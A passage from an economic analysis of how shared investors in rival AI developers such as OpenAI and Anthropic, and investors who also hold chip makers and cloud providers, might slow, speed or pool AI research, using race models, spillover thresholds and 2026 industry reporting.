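Investors without voting control can still influence a company, most obviously by refusing to give it more money. Shared investors in drug start-ups did this when they stopped funding lagging projects. OpenAI looks more exposed to such pressure than Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale. That is more than the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments that Zinner says fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, but Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments over a longer period.

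A shortage of money would slow OpenAI down whether or not its investors owned shares in Anthropic. Common ownership would be the cause only if investors held back because of their other stakes and nobody else was willing to replace them. Those conditions are hard to meet for a company with hundreds of investors, and harder still for one that can sell shares to the public.

Investors can also influence companies through board seats and information. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board after Spark led a funding round in 2023. But a typical investor in both developers has a small stake and no board seat. Business partners may learn more than such an investor does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus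 that these arrangements give the partners "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and that the partners could use what they learn to compete with it.

Common ownership could weaken competition through managers' pay, even if investors never discuss rivals with managers. Suppose a bonus plan would cost a developer $50 million and lead its managers to bring in an additional $100 million for the company, $60 million of which would come from a rival. Someone who owns only the developer would gain from the plan. An investor with equal stakes in both companies would lose, because the two companies together would earn only $40 million more and pay out $50 million in bonuses. If investors with stakes in both companies dominate, they have no reason to demand the plan, and managers with weaker incentives may compete less hard.

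Diversified investors are less likely to weaken the incentive to compete at companies whose founders and employees own many shares. These people gain a great deal when their own company wins, and investors can't easily change that. At Anthropic, the founders also control the general vote, so investors could not impose a different pay policy on them.

### SoftBank and the ride-hailing companies

SoftBank's investments in ride-hailing companies show what a common owner with more formal power might do. In January 2018, a group led by SoftBank bought a large stake in Uber, with SoftBank itself taking about 15% of the company. SoftBank received two seats on Uber's board, and Uber ended its early shareholders' extra votes as part of the deal. SoftBank was also a major investor in Grab, Uber's main competitor in Southeast Asia. Around the time of the deal, Rajeev Misra, a SoftBank executive, publicly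 advised Uber to concentrate on its core markets, such as the United States and Europe.

Two months later, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Singapore's competition authority found that the sale had substantially reduced competition and that fares had risen, and it fined the two companies a total of S$13 million. Critics attributed the deal to an investor that wanted its companies to stop competing with each other.

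It is hard to say how much SoftBank's stake in Grab mattered. Uber was spending heavily in a region where it was losing money, so an investor who owned only Uber might have given the same advice. Uber had also sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016, before SoftBank invested in Uber. At most, one can infer that an investor with board seats and large stakes in both companies is well placed to encourage such a deal.

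SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, about the same share as it held in Uber. But OpenAI's foundation appoints the board, and Anthropic's large outside shareholders have no votes. The ride-hailing companies also ended their rivalry by selling a business, which competition authorities can see and investigate. If an AI developer decided to train its next model a little more slowly, authorities would find that much harder to detect.

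### What investors say they want

Investors who back rival AI developers mostly say they don't want to miss the winner. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told the New York Times that few large funds want to say they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ethan Choi, a partner at Khosla Ventures, which backs OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times in February 2026 that some firms had "lowered the bar for conflicts" because companies like these two are so rare. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares the approach to buying an index fund.

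Some investors have negotiated over the conflict. Sound Ventures, the talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, had already invested in OpenAI when it became interested in Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it first got permission from both companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. An investor who needs the founders' permission to buy shares has limited power to influence how hard their companies compete.

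None of these investors said they wanted the developers to slow down. Still, anyone with equal stakes in two companies gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, whatever their reason for buying the shares. People who bought shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion are also counting on rapid growth. They would benefit if OpenAI and Anthropic spent less on competing with each other, but could lose a great deal if AI as a whole arrived later.

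## Slowing down or pooling: what spillovers and rivalry among AI developers imply

Common owners would want AI developers to do more research if the developers learn a great deal from one another, and less if progress at one mainly takes customers from the others. Nobody has measured either effect among AI developers, but there is indirect evidence on both.

### What developers learn from one another

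One sign of learning is how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A proprietary model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Other prominent open-weight models since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

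The measured gap between leading AI developers and their followers depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public scores may therefore make followers look closer than they are.

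A short gap does not prove that followers learned from the leader. A company that did all its own research but started three months later would be just as far behind as one that copied everything. The spillover parameter β would be zero for the company that did its own research and close to 1 for the one that copied.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more direct evidence of spillovers. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research for little more than the price of using the leader's product. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. It also cites testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped narrow the lead to four to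 six months.

But spillovers benefit a common owner only if they reach another company the owner holds. An investor who owns Anthropic and OpenAI but not Moonshot gains nothing from what Moonshot learns from Anthropic. That investor benefits from what OpenAI and Anthropic learn from each other, for which there is less evidence. Researchers do move between the two companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such moves can carry knowledge between the companies, but individual cases don't establish how much.

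Developers can also limit what others learn. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Rivals without access to a model cannot distill it. Raschka adds that developers may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, in which case followers are further behind than they appear from released models.

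### What developers take from one another

The leading models are close substitutes for many purposes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 points, Kimi 55, and other models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 53 each. Kimi cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5.

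Switching can also be easy. Willison tried Kimi with a tool that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format. A programmer whose software uses that format may need to change little more than the service's address and the model's name.

Customers respond quickly to a good new model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Some of those subscribers may have left a rival, but others may have been new to AI or kept their old subscriptions. Only the sales that rivals lost count as business stealing. The episode also shows that a company without spare computing capacity cannot take many customers from its rivals.

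Being first has some value, but perhaps only briefly. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most capable model, but open models cut costs dramatically once they can do a given task. The best proprietary models stay ahead by making new, more valuable tasks possible, so a developer that stopped improving its models would lose much of its advantage within months.

Distillation creates both spillovers and business stealing, because the follower uses what it has learned to sell a cheaper substitute. American authorities estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

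### Why moderate spillovers would mean more capability research

In the model of gradual cost-cutting, common ownership raises research when β exceeds a/(2 + a(n−1)), where a is product similarity and n is the number of firms. Suppose there are five developers and their products have a similarity of 0.8, which is a guess based on how close they seem. The threshold is then

0.8 / (2 + 0.8 × 4) = 0.8 / 5.2 = 0.15.

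Common ownership leads to more research if each developer gets more than about 15% of the benefit of another's research. That threshold is well below the average spillover (β) of 0.4 to 0.5 that López and Vives cite for the wider economy.

The guess about product similarity has little effect on the threshold. With five developers, the threshold is 0.17 if their products are identical and 0.13 if similarity is 0.5. The number of developers matters more. With two developers and a similarity of 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.29.

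Research in this model means work that makes a product cheaper or better, which for an AI developer is capability research. In this model, large spillovers would therefore lead common owners to speed AI up, so evidence of such spillovers should not reassure someone who hopes common ownership will slow it down.

### Why a winner-take-all prize pushes the other way

The threshold assumes that every developer profits from its own research, even those that are slightly behind. If the first developer to reach some goal takes the whole prize, a discovery that helps a rival only brings that prize closer and changes who is likely to win it.

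Loury's model of a patent race can include spillovers if each developer's hazard rate depends on its own research plus β times the research of the others. Among n similar developers, the benefit to one of them of doing slightly more research is then proportional to

r × [1 + κβ(n−1)] + (1−κ)(1−β) × (rivals' combined hazard rate),

where r is the discount rate. The first term is the benefit of getting the prize sooner, including the benefit to other developers with the same owners. The second is the benefit of winning it instead of a rival. A higher profit weight κ increases the first term and shrinks the second. Comparing the two changes shows that common ownership encourages research only if

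β > h / (h + r),

where h is one developer's hazard rate. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each of five developers has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, so that the first success takes a year on average. β would then have to exceed 0.67, more than four times the threshold for gradual progress.

The next table compares the two models when κ rises from 0 to 0.2. The gradual model uses γ = 5 and a similarity of 0.8. For the race model, it shows how much the benefit of additional research changes at the original speed.

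| Spillovers β | Gradual progress: change in research | Winner-take-all race: change in benefit of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −8% | −17% |
| 0.2 | +4% | −15% |
| 0.4 | +20% | −11% |
| 0.8 | +60% | +12% |

Most of the estimated weights between Anthropic and OpenAI are below 0.2, so the effects among real developers are probably smaller than those in the table.

For values of β between about 0.15 and 0.67, the direction of common ownership's effect depends on how long a lead lasts. AI developers have caught up with each other quickly so far, which looks more like gradual progress than a race for a lasting lead. But a company that expects AI to take over AI research might think even a short lead could become permanent.

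Gan takes a position in between. In his model, a company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if it had no lead. His formula gives a company that is three months ahead a 39% chance. These odds follow from the speed he assumed for the race, not from market data.

### Safety research

Safety research is more likely than capability research to benefit from common ownership. If one developer finds a way to stop its model from helping to build a weapon, other developers can probably use the method too, and few customers will change supplier because of it. In the cost-cutting model, with no business stealing, five developers of equal size, κ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, counting the benefit to the other four raises a developer's reward for research by 0.2 × 0.8 × 4, or 64%.

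The distinction is imperfect because some safety work also wins customers. A bank, for example, may choose a model because it leaks less data. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

The increase would also start from a low level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have weak incentives to prevent harm that falls on other people, appears late or is hard to trace. Common ownership would correct this only for harm to other developers.

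Developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The group also plans to try sharing with non-member developers.

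The sums involved are small. The group's director told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in almost three years (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Anthropic alone has about $70 billion of contractual commitments due within a year. The sharing also does not show that common owners have any influence, because companies with separate owners would want to know about a jailbreak that might work on their own models too.

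Developers may also use part of any safety improvement to go faster. In Gan's main example, 25% more safety knowledge would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they speed up.

### Release timing

A developer that has finished an AI system must decide when to release it. Waiting allows more testing and keeps competitors from distilling the system, but it also gives them time to release theirs first. The models of AI races suggest that partial common ownership does little to delay a release if a rival is about to release a similar system.

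Distillation makes this problem worse. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have equally capable models, and Anthropic restricts its model to trusted partners to keep foreign developers from copying it. If OpenAI releases its model to everyone, those developers can copy that one instead, so Anthropic gives up sales and protects very little. Common owners would prefer both companies to wait, but each company would still need to believe that the other will wait.

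An explicit agreement could provide that confidence, but it might be illegal. Just Security notes that coordinated limits on releases could resemble an agreement to restrict output, which American antitrust law may prohibit outright. In its example, developers would like to let the government examine new models for longer than the 30 days that a recent executive order requests. Each might hesitate to offer this alone, for fear of falling behind, or to discuss it with the others.

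A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect joint delays of this kind. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a model and prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce listed security risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers' organization advised the bill's sponsors.

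A manager who waits in order to protect the shareholders' other investments has not colluded if there was no agreement to wait. But without an agreement, the manager cannot be sure that the rival will wait too.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Joint testing could reduce the temptation to release a model early, but it could also let large developers set rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow.

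### The argument that shared owners would slow the race

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on capability research, and $4 billion of each budget serves only to keep up with the other. If both cut that $4 billion, neither falls behind, and together they save $8 billion a year, of which an investor who owns 5% of each gains $400 million. Slower development may also lower the risk of an accident that would damage both investments. An investor with shares in only one developer would want only the rival to cut its spending.

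How much the race would slow depends on how much of the spending aims to beat rivals. Gan's results suggest that this share could be large. In his main example, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing companies and companies that maximize joint profit. But the figure depends on the order in which he changes the assumptions. If each company first takes full account of the danger its research creates for the others, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%.

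The most serious objection is that research may be profitable even when it does not put a developer ahead of its rivals. A better model can do jobs no earlier model could, which brings new revenue to the whole industry. Common owners want that revenue as much as anyone, and if developers also learn from one another's work, the owners have a reason to want more research. The three-month lag behind the best models supports this objection because it suggests developers cannot keep a market to themselves for long.

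The case for slowing down is therefore weaker for the yearly competition to sell better models than for a final race to build AI that can improve itself. Even in that race, common owners would need enough influence to change a decision that founders and board members may consider the most important of their careers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Separately owned companies can also prefer a joint slowdown to a race, so these statements are not evidence that common owners influenced them. Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, and in his model it would not slow the race because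 each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

### The argument that they would pool their work

Common owners might also save money by having developers share work instead of doing less of it. The similar test scores suggest that developers duplicate much of each other's work. In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot had separately trained models that scored within five points of each other. If five developers each spent $1 billion to train nearly the same model, sharing one would save up to $4 billion.

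Some of this duplication is useful. Several attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, and customers pay less when they can choose between similar models. Developers that build on the same model would also inherit the same flaws. But an investor who owns all the developers pays for every training run and gains little from price competition, so common owners have more reason than customers to want pooling.

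Whether pooling research slows AI development depends on what the developers do with the computing power they save. In the main example of Gan's model, each of three companies uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. If they shared all their capability research and duplicated none of it, they could keep up the same pace with a third of the computing power. This would free 33% of each company's total computing power for other uses. The table applies Gan's equations to this case.

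| What happens to the saved computing power | Length of the race (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling, so nothing is saved | 18 | 75% |
| It serves customers | 18 | 75% |
| It goes to safety research | 18 | about 35% |
| It goes back into capability research | 12.5 | about 85% |

The main objection to pooling is that the companies could choose the last row. They would have a reason to if they still competed for a prize with each other or with a company outside the pool. Investors who need rapid growth to justify what they paid might encourage this choice. In drug development, shared investors often moved lagging start-ups to other projects rather than ending the research.

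Gan reaches a more optimistic conclusion about sharing. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would fully share the danger that its research increased. The companies would slow down to the pace that maximizes their joint profit. But Gan measures shared research by the average of the companies' contributions, so he leaves out the speed they could gain by not repeating one another's work. He also notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, which brings back part of the race.

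Sharing discoveries may slow a race more reliably if it comes with a condition. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leadership are high, the pact works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Common ownership could make a similar arrangement between companies easier, because the leading company's owners would receive part of the value of what it gives away.

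Antitrust concerns currently restrict even modest cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Companies this cautious about discussing a common threat are unlikely to be secretly dividing up training runs, although their large investors might one day openly propose that they do so.

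### Sharing profits instead of control

Common ownership gives some investors a stake in several developers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more deliberate way to spread the gains from AI. Companies would promise in advance to donate much of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. Because nobody yet knows which company will earn such profits, or whether any will, the promise costs little when a company makes it.

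The main purpose was to spread the benefits, but a similar idea might also reduce racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing windfalls between companies as one way to make competition less winner-take-all.

Whether giving away part of the prize makes developers safer depends on who receives it. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and the winner must give away 40. If the 40 goes to charity, the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this does not make the developers any safer, because winning and avoiding a disaster lose value in the same proportion. If the two developers instead split the 40 equally, the winner ends up with 80 and the loser with 20. The loser then has a quarter as much as the winner, which has the same effect as a κ of 0.25. In the earlier example with two teams that do not know their capabilities,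 the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 67%.

A charitable donation helps more if a developer also has an ordinary business that a catastrophe would destroy. In Gan's model, a company accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) by at least 0.083. Halving the prize lowers the required reduction to about 0.058, because the prize is then worth less relative to the business at risk.

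The usual objection to a windfall clause is that it would be hard to enforce. A company rich enough to owe the money could also afford to move its profits elsewhere or fight the claim in court for years. The clause may also have no effect on competition for smaller profits, which are most of what developers compete for today.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes distributing shares instead of donations. Companies developing artificial general intelligence would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, under rules set by the host country. He argues that this would be fairer than a nationalized American project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. He also thinks rival countries might be somewhat less willing to join a risky race if they owned part of the leading company, though he does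 not expect them to give up their own projects.

The profit weight gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Bostrom mentions 20% as a possible limit on any one country's holdings. A country that owned all of its own AI project and 20% of the leading company would give the leader's profit a weight of 0.2, which is modest. The weight also covers only money, and governments may care more about military power.

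Bostrom's proposal has a multi-company version and a single-company version. In the single-company version, the company could buy its competitors, and the American government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. That would end the race among the companies it bought but give it a great deal of power. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

Selling shares widely does not by itself give the new owners much influence. Thousands of tiny stakes add almost nothing to κ, so most of the effect would come from large funds that hold shares for other people. Bostrom's illustration also includes shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the public held 900 million shares with one vote each, and founders held a million shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have 53% of the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too.

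Critics object that the plan would legitimize enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who they think have made the world less safe. Governments could tax those fortunes, and Bostrom expects taxes to spread some of the profits to people who own no shares. Another concern is that new investors would give developers more money to race with. This applies mainly when companies issue new shares, because money spent on existing shares goes to the sellers.

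## Rivals outside the shared ownership, and owners who also hold suppliers

Common owners can slow only the developers they own and can influence. Any other developer stays in the race, which gives the commonly owned developers a reason not to slow down.

### A race with three firms

Suppose three identical firms, A, B and C, compete in the earlier patent race example, with the same costs, prize and discount rate of 0.1. The numbers are again only illustrative.

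If A and B have exactly the same owners, the profit weight κ between them is 1, and they choose the speeds that maximize their combined value,

[100(h_A + h_B) − 50(h_A² + h_B²)] / (0.1 + h_A + h_B + h_C).

C is an outsider and maximizes only its own value.

| Ownership | Hazard rate of A and of B | Hazard rate of C | Expected wait (years) | C's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 33% |
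| A and B share owners | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 39% |
| All three share owners | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.47 | 33% |

Common ownership of all three firms adds more than a year to the expected wait. If only two are commonly owned, the increase is about five weeks, 9% as much.

The delay is short because A and B have little to gain from waiting, not because C speeds up. C slows down a little, since slower rivals give it a better chance of winning later. Without C, the owners of A and B would choose a hazard rate of 0.27 for each firm. With C in the race, C might win during any month in which they save money by waiting. C's hazard rate appears next to the discount rate in the denominator, so C affects A and B exactly as a discount rate of 0.87 would.

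The outsider, C, also gets most of the benefit. Its value rises by about 4, from 19.1 to 23.0, while the combined value of A and B rises by about 2.5.

A profit weight of 1 is far above any estimate for real AI developers. If A and B instead give each other's profits a weight of 0.2, the expected wait increases by six days, or by about 20 days if all three firms do so.

The slowdown also makes the outsider more likely to win, which can raise the overall risk if the outsider is less careful. Suppose C's system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and A's or B's a 20% chance. With separate owners, the overall risk is 23.3%. When A and B fully share owners, it rises to 23.9% because C wins more often. To offset this, A and B would have to use the extra five weeks to lower their own risk from 20% to about 19%, which may be achievable. If they only saved money during those weeks,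 the slowdown would make the race slightly more dangerous.

### When the outsider is behind

Common owners can slow the race much more if the outsider is weak. In the next table, C has to pay more than A or B for the same speed.

| Cost of C's research | Wait if A and B are separate (years) | Wait if A and B share owners (years) | C's chance of winning in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's and B's | 0.41 | 0.51 | 39% |
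| 3 times as high | 0.55 | 0.83 | 24% |
| 10 times as high | 0.65 | 1.25 | 12% |
| No outsider | 0.72 | 1.85 | – |

When C's costs are ten times as high, common ownership of A and B nearly doubles the wait. Anything that raises an outsider's costs, such as limits on the chips it can buy, therefore makes it easier for the other developers to slow down.

Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders for an investor who owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic but none in China. The best Chinese developer is now about three months behind, and would catch up in about six months if it kept its pace while the leaders halved theirs.

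That assumes the follower's progress does not depend on the leaders'. A developer that relies on distilling American models would slow down if those models improved more slowly. The race model leaves this out because each firm's hazard rate in it depends only on that firm's own research. Chinese developers seem to both distill American models and do their own research, so a slowdown among American developers would probably slow them somewhat, but not in proportion.

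### Developers that investors own but cannot steer

A founder-controlled company, such as Meta or Elon Musk's xAI (now part of his company SpaceX), competes like an outsider even if common owners hold its shares. But its rivals may not treat it as an outsider, because their shareholders can also own part of it.

Suppose investors own equal shares of A, B and C, and C's founder cares only about C's profit. A and B now give C's profit the same weight as their own, so losing to C is no worse for them than winning. Their hazard rates fall to 0.30 each, from 0.59 when C was a true outsider. The expected wait rises to 0.78 years, and C's chance of winning rises to 53%.

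The investors get a longer delay this way, but mostly by letting the founder win. Whether this makes the race safer depends on how careful that founder is. The longer delay also requires the managers of A and B to accept losing for the sake of their shareholders' other holdings, which seems unlikely at developers controlled by founders or nonprofits.

### Softer competition attracts new firms

Common ownership can also speed up a race by drawing in a new outsider. Suppose C does not exist yet, and starting it would cost 20. If A and B have separate owners, C could expect to earn 19.1 from the race, so nobody starts it, and the expected wait is 0.72 years. If A and B fully share owners, C could expect to earn 23.0, so someone starts it, and the expected wait falls to 0.51 years.

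This happens only if the cost of starting is between 19.1 and 23.0. If it is lower, C enters in either case, and if it is higher, C never does.

The same attraction exists in markets for finished products. *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) models firms that decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter a market and then choose how much to sell. Common ownership softens competition, which makes entry more profitable. But if a potential entrant shares owners with the other firms, its managers also consider the profit those firms would lose, which discourages entry. More common ownership can increase entry when there are many firms and little common ownership, but it reduces entry when there are few firms or common ownership is already high.

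A company without ownership ties to the others, which Vives and Vravosinos call a maverick, considers only the higher profit from entering a market. They point out that mavericks may enter when commonly owned firms stay out. In their analysis, when start-ups acquire common owners only after entering, more of them enter because they expect high prices, but customers still pay more and total surplus falls.

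Vives and Vravosinos cite work by Eldar and Grennan arguing that common ownership of listed companies creates openings for start-ups, and that venture capital firms concentrate on the markets where this happens. Start-ups that enter these markets as outsiders to the shared ownership may therefore soon have investors in common with one another.

Building a leading AI model also costs so much that softer competition alone may not attract many new developers. Vives and Vravosinos calculate that, in concentrated markets, higher entry costs reduce entry by commonly owned firms more than by separately owned ones. But they also find that common ownership is most likely to benefit the public where fixed costs are very large, because it leads fewer firms to pay for the same thing. They give drug discovery as an example, and training large models may be similar.

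### Investors who also own the chip maker

So far, we have assumed that the owners' only interest in AI is the developers' profits. But developers spend much of their money on chips and cloud computing, and a fund that holds the whole stock market also owns the companies that sell these.

Suppose a developer is considering spending another $10 billion on computing. The spending would bring in $12 billion in revenue, $4 billion of it taken from other developers. The developer's own profit would rise by $2 billion, but the developers' joint profit would fall by $2 billion. If $6 billion of the spending goes to chips, and the chip maker keeps 75 cents of each dollar after production costs, the chip maker would earn another $4.5 billion.

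| What the investor owns | Investor's gain from the additional spending |
|---|---|
| 5% of this developer | +$100 million |
| 5% of every developer | −$100 million |
| 5% of every developer and 5% of the chip maker | +$125 million |

An investor with stakes in all the developers but not the chip maker would prefer the developer not to spend the money. If the investor also owns part of the chip maker, in this example it favors the spending whenever its percentage stake in the chip maker is more than 44% as large as its stakes in the developers. An index fund that owns about the same percentage of every company easily meets that condition.

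The margin in the example is realistic. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported a gross margin of 75% in August 2026. In the following quarter, its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers.

The result depends on additional orders increasing chip production. If the chip maker is already selling all it can produce, one developer's order only displaces another's. The chip maker can still gain by raising its prices, but developers lose exactly what it gains, so an investor with equal stakes in the chip maker and all the developers gains nothing.

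Investors who also own chip makers and cloud providers have less reason to suggest that developers share training runs, because much of what the developers would save would be lost sales for those suppliers.

A chipmaker earns as much from chips used to serve customers or run safety tests as from chips used to train the next model. An owner of suppliers could therefore accept a slowdown in capability research if developers kept buying computing power for other purposes. But future demand for computing power depends partly on new models being able to do new kinds of work, so such an owner also has a reason to want capability research.

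### Nvidia's stakes in the developers

Nvidia also invests in several AI developers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia spent almost 12 times as much on other companies' shares in the nine months to late October 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. Its largest investment is a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners*, and it also owns shares in Anthropic and xAI.

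These holdings make Nvidia a common owner of competing developers, but they are small compared with its interest in selling chips. If OpenAI was worth $840 billion after its funding round earlier in the year, a $30 billion stake is about 3.6% of the company. If OpenAI made the additional purchase in the example, Nvidia would gain about $72 million through its shares and $4.5 billion through chip sales. Losses at the other developers it partly owns would barely change this comparison.

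A supplier benefits when several customers build their own models, even if they duplicate one another's work. Nvidia's public statements fit this interest. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in April that Nvidia wanted to support "all" companies developing foundation models rather than pick winners. In August he welcomed "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel".

Some of Nvidia's investments also help customers buy its chips. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* notes that the OpenAI investment came with commitments to buy computing over several years. With the numbers from the example, if Nvidia buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on computing, Nvidia gets $4.5 billion back as profit on chips. If the developer could not have bought the chips otherwise, the shares cost Nvidia a net $5.5 billion. Nvidia can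 therefore afford to finance a faster race than an ordinary investor would.

Nvidia also guarantees other companies' debts. By November, these guarantees had reached $118 billion, most of them for a single data center project in Ohio. In July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee for a huge OpenAI data center, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) put the guarantees under discussion at almost $250 billion.

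The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. This gives Nvidia a strong reason to prevent anything that would reduce that spending, including an agreement among developers to slow down.

Nvidia could also influence the race by deciding who gets scarce chips. Jing, a former investigator at the US Federal Trade Commission who owns Nvidia shares, argues in ProMarket that Nvidia has a reason to favor the developers it has invested in, though she knows of no public evidence that it has done so. If it did, the excluded developers would become weaker competitors, and in the race model, the others could slow down with less risk of losing. But Nvidia would give up sales to the excluded developers, and the favored ones might use their chips to go faster.

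### Cloud providers and their partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to AI developers in which they own shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, required all three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is based on what they provided up to September 2024. It is not a formal economic analysis and does not estimate how the partnerships affected research or prices.

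FTC staff found that developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. According to press reports the staff collected, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

Some cloud providers considered the sales a major reason to invest. One provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. One provider also noted that it risked little by building data centers for its partner, because if the partner ran out of money, it could use the equipment itself or rent it to someone else.

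Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, however little say its shareholders Amazon and Google have in running the company. Such a commitment reduces what a developer saves by slowing down, because it pays for the computing power whether or not it uses it. These contracts may therefore do more to maintain a race than common shareholders could do to slow it.

The FTC's documents also contain some of the most direct evidence that a stake in a developer can affect the investor's own research. Executives at one cloud provider agreed in a meeting that it did not make sense to spend twice on generative AI, given the company's investment in its partner. Common ownership models predict this saving in duplicated research. But at least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a serious developer of its own models, and at least one planned to train its models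 on its partner's outputs.

These documents show the effect of a whole partnership, not just of the shares. A cloud provider that can use its partner's models has less need to build its own, even if it owns no shares in the partner. All three cloud providers have also continued to develop models since the meeting, which limits how much one can conclude from it.

A supply contract can create a similar interest without any shareholding. According to Jing, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power in a $45 billion deal, even though its own Grok models compete with Claude. She suggests that SpaceX might compete less hard with such a large customer. It would also have a reason to want Anthropic to keep buying.

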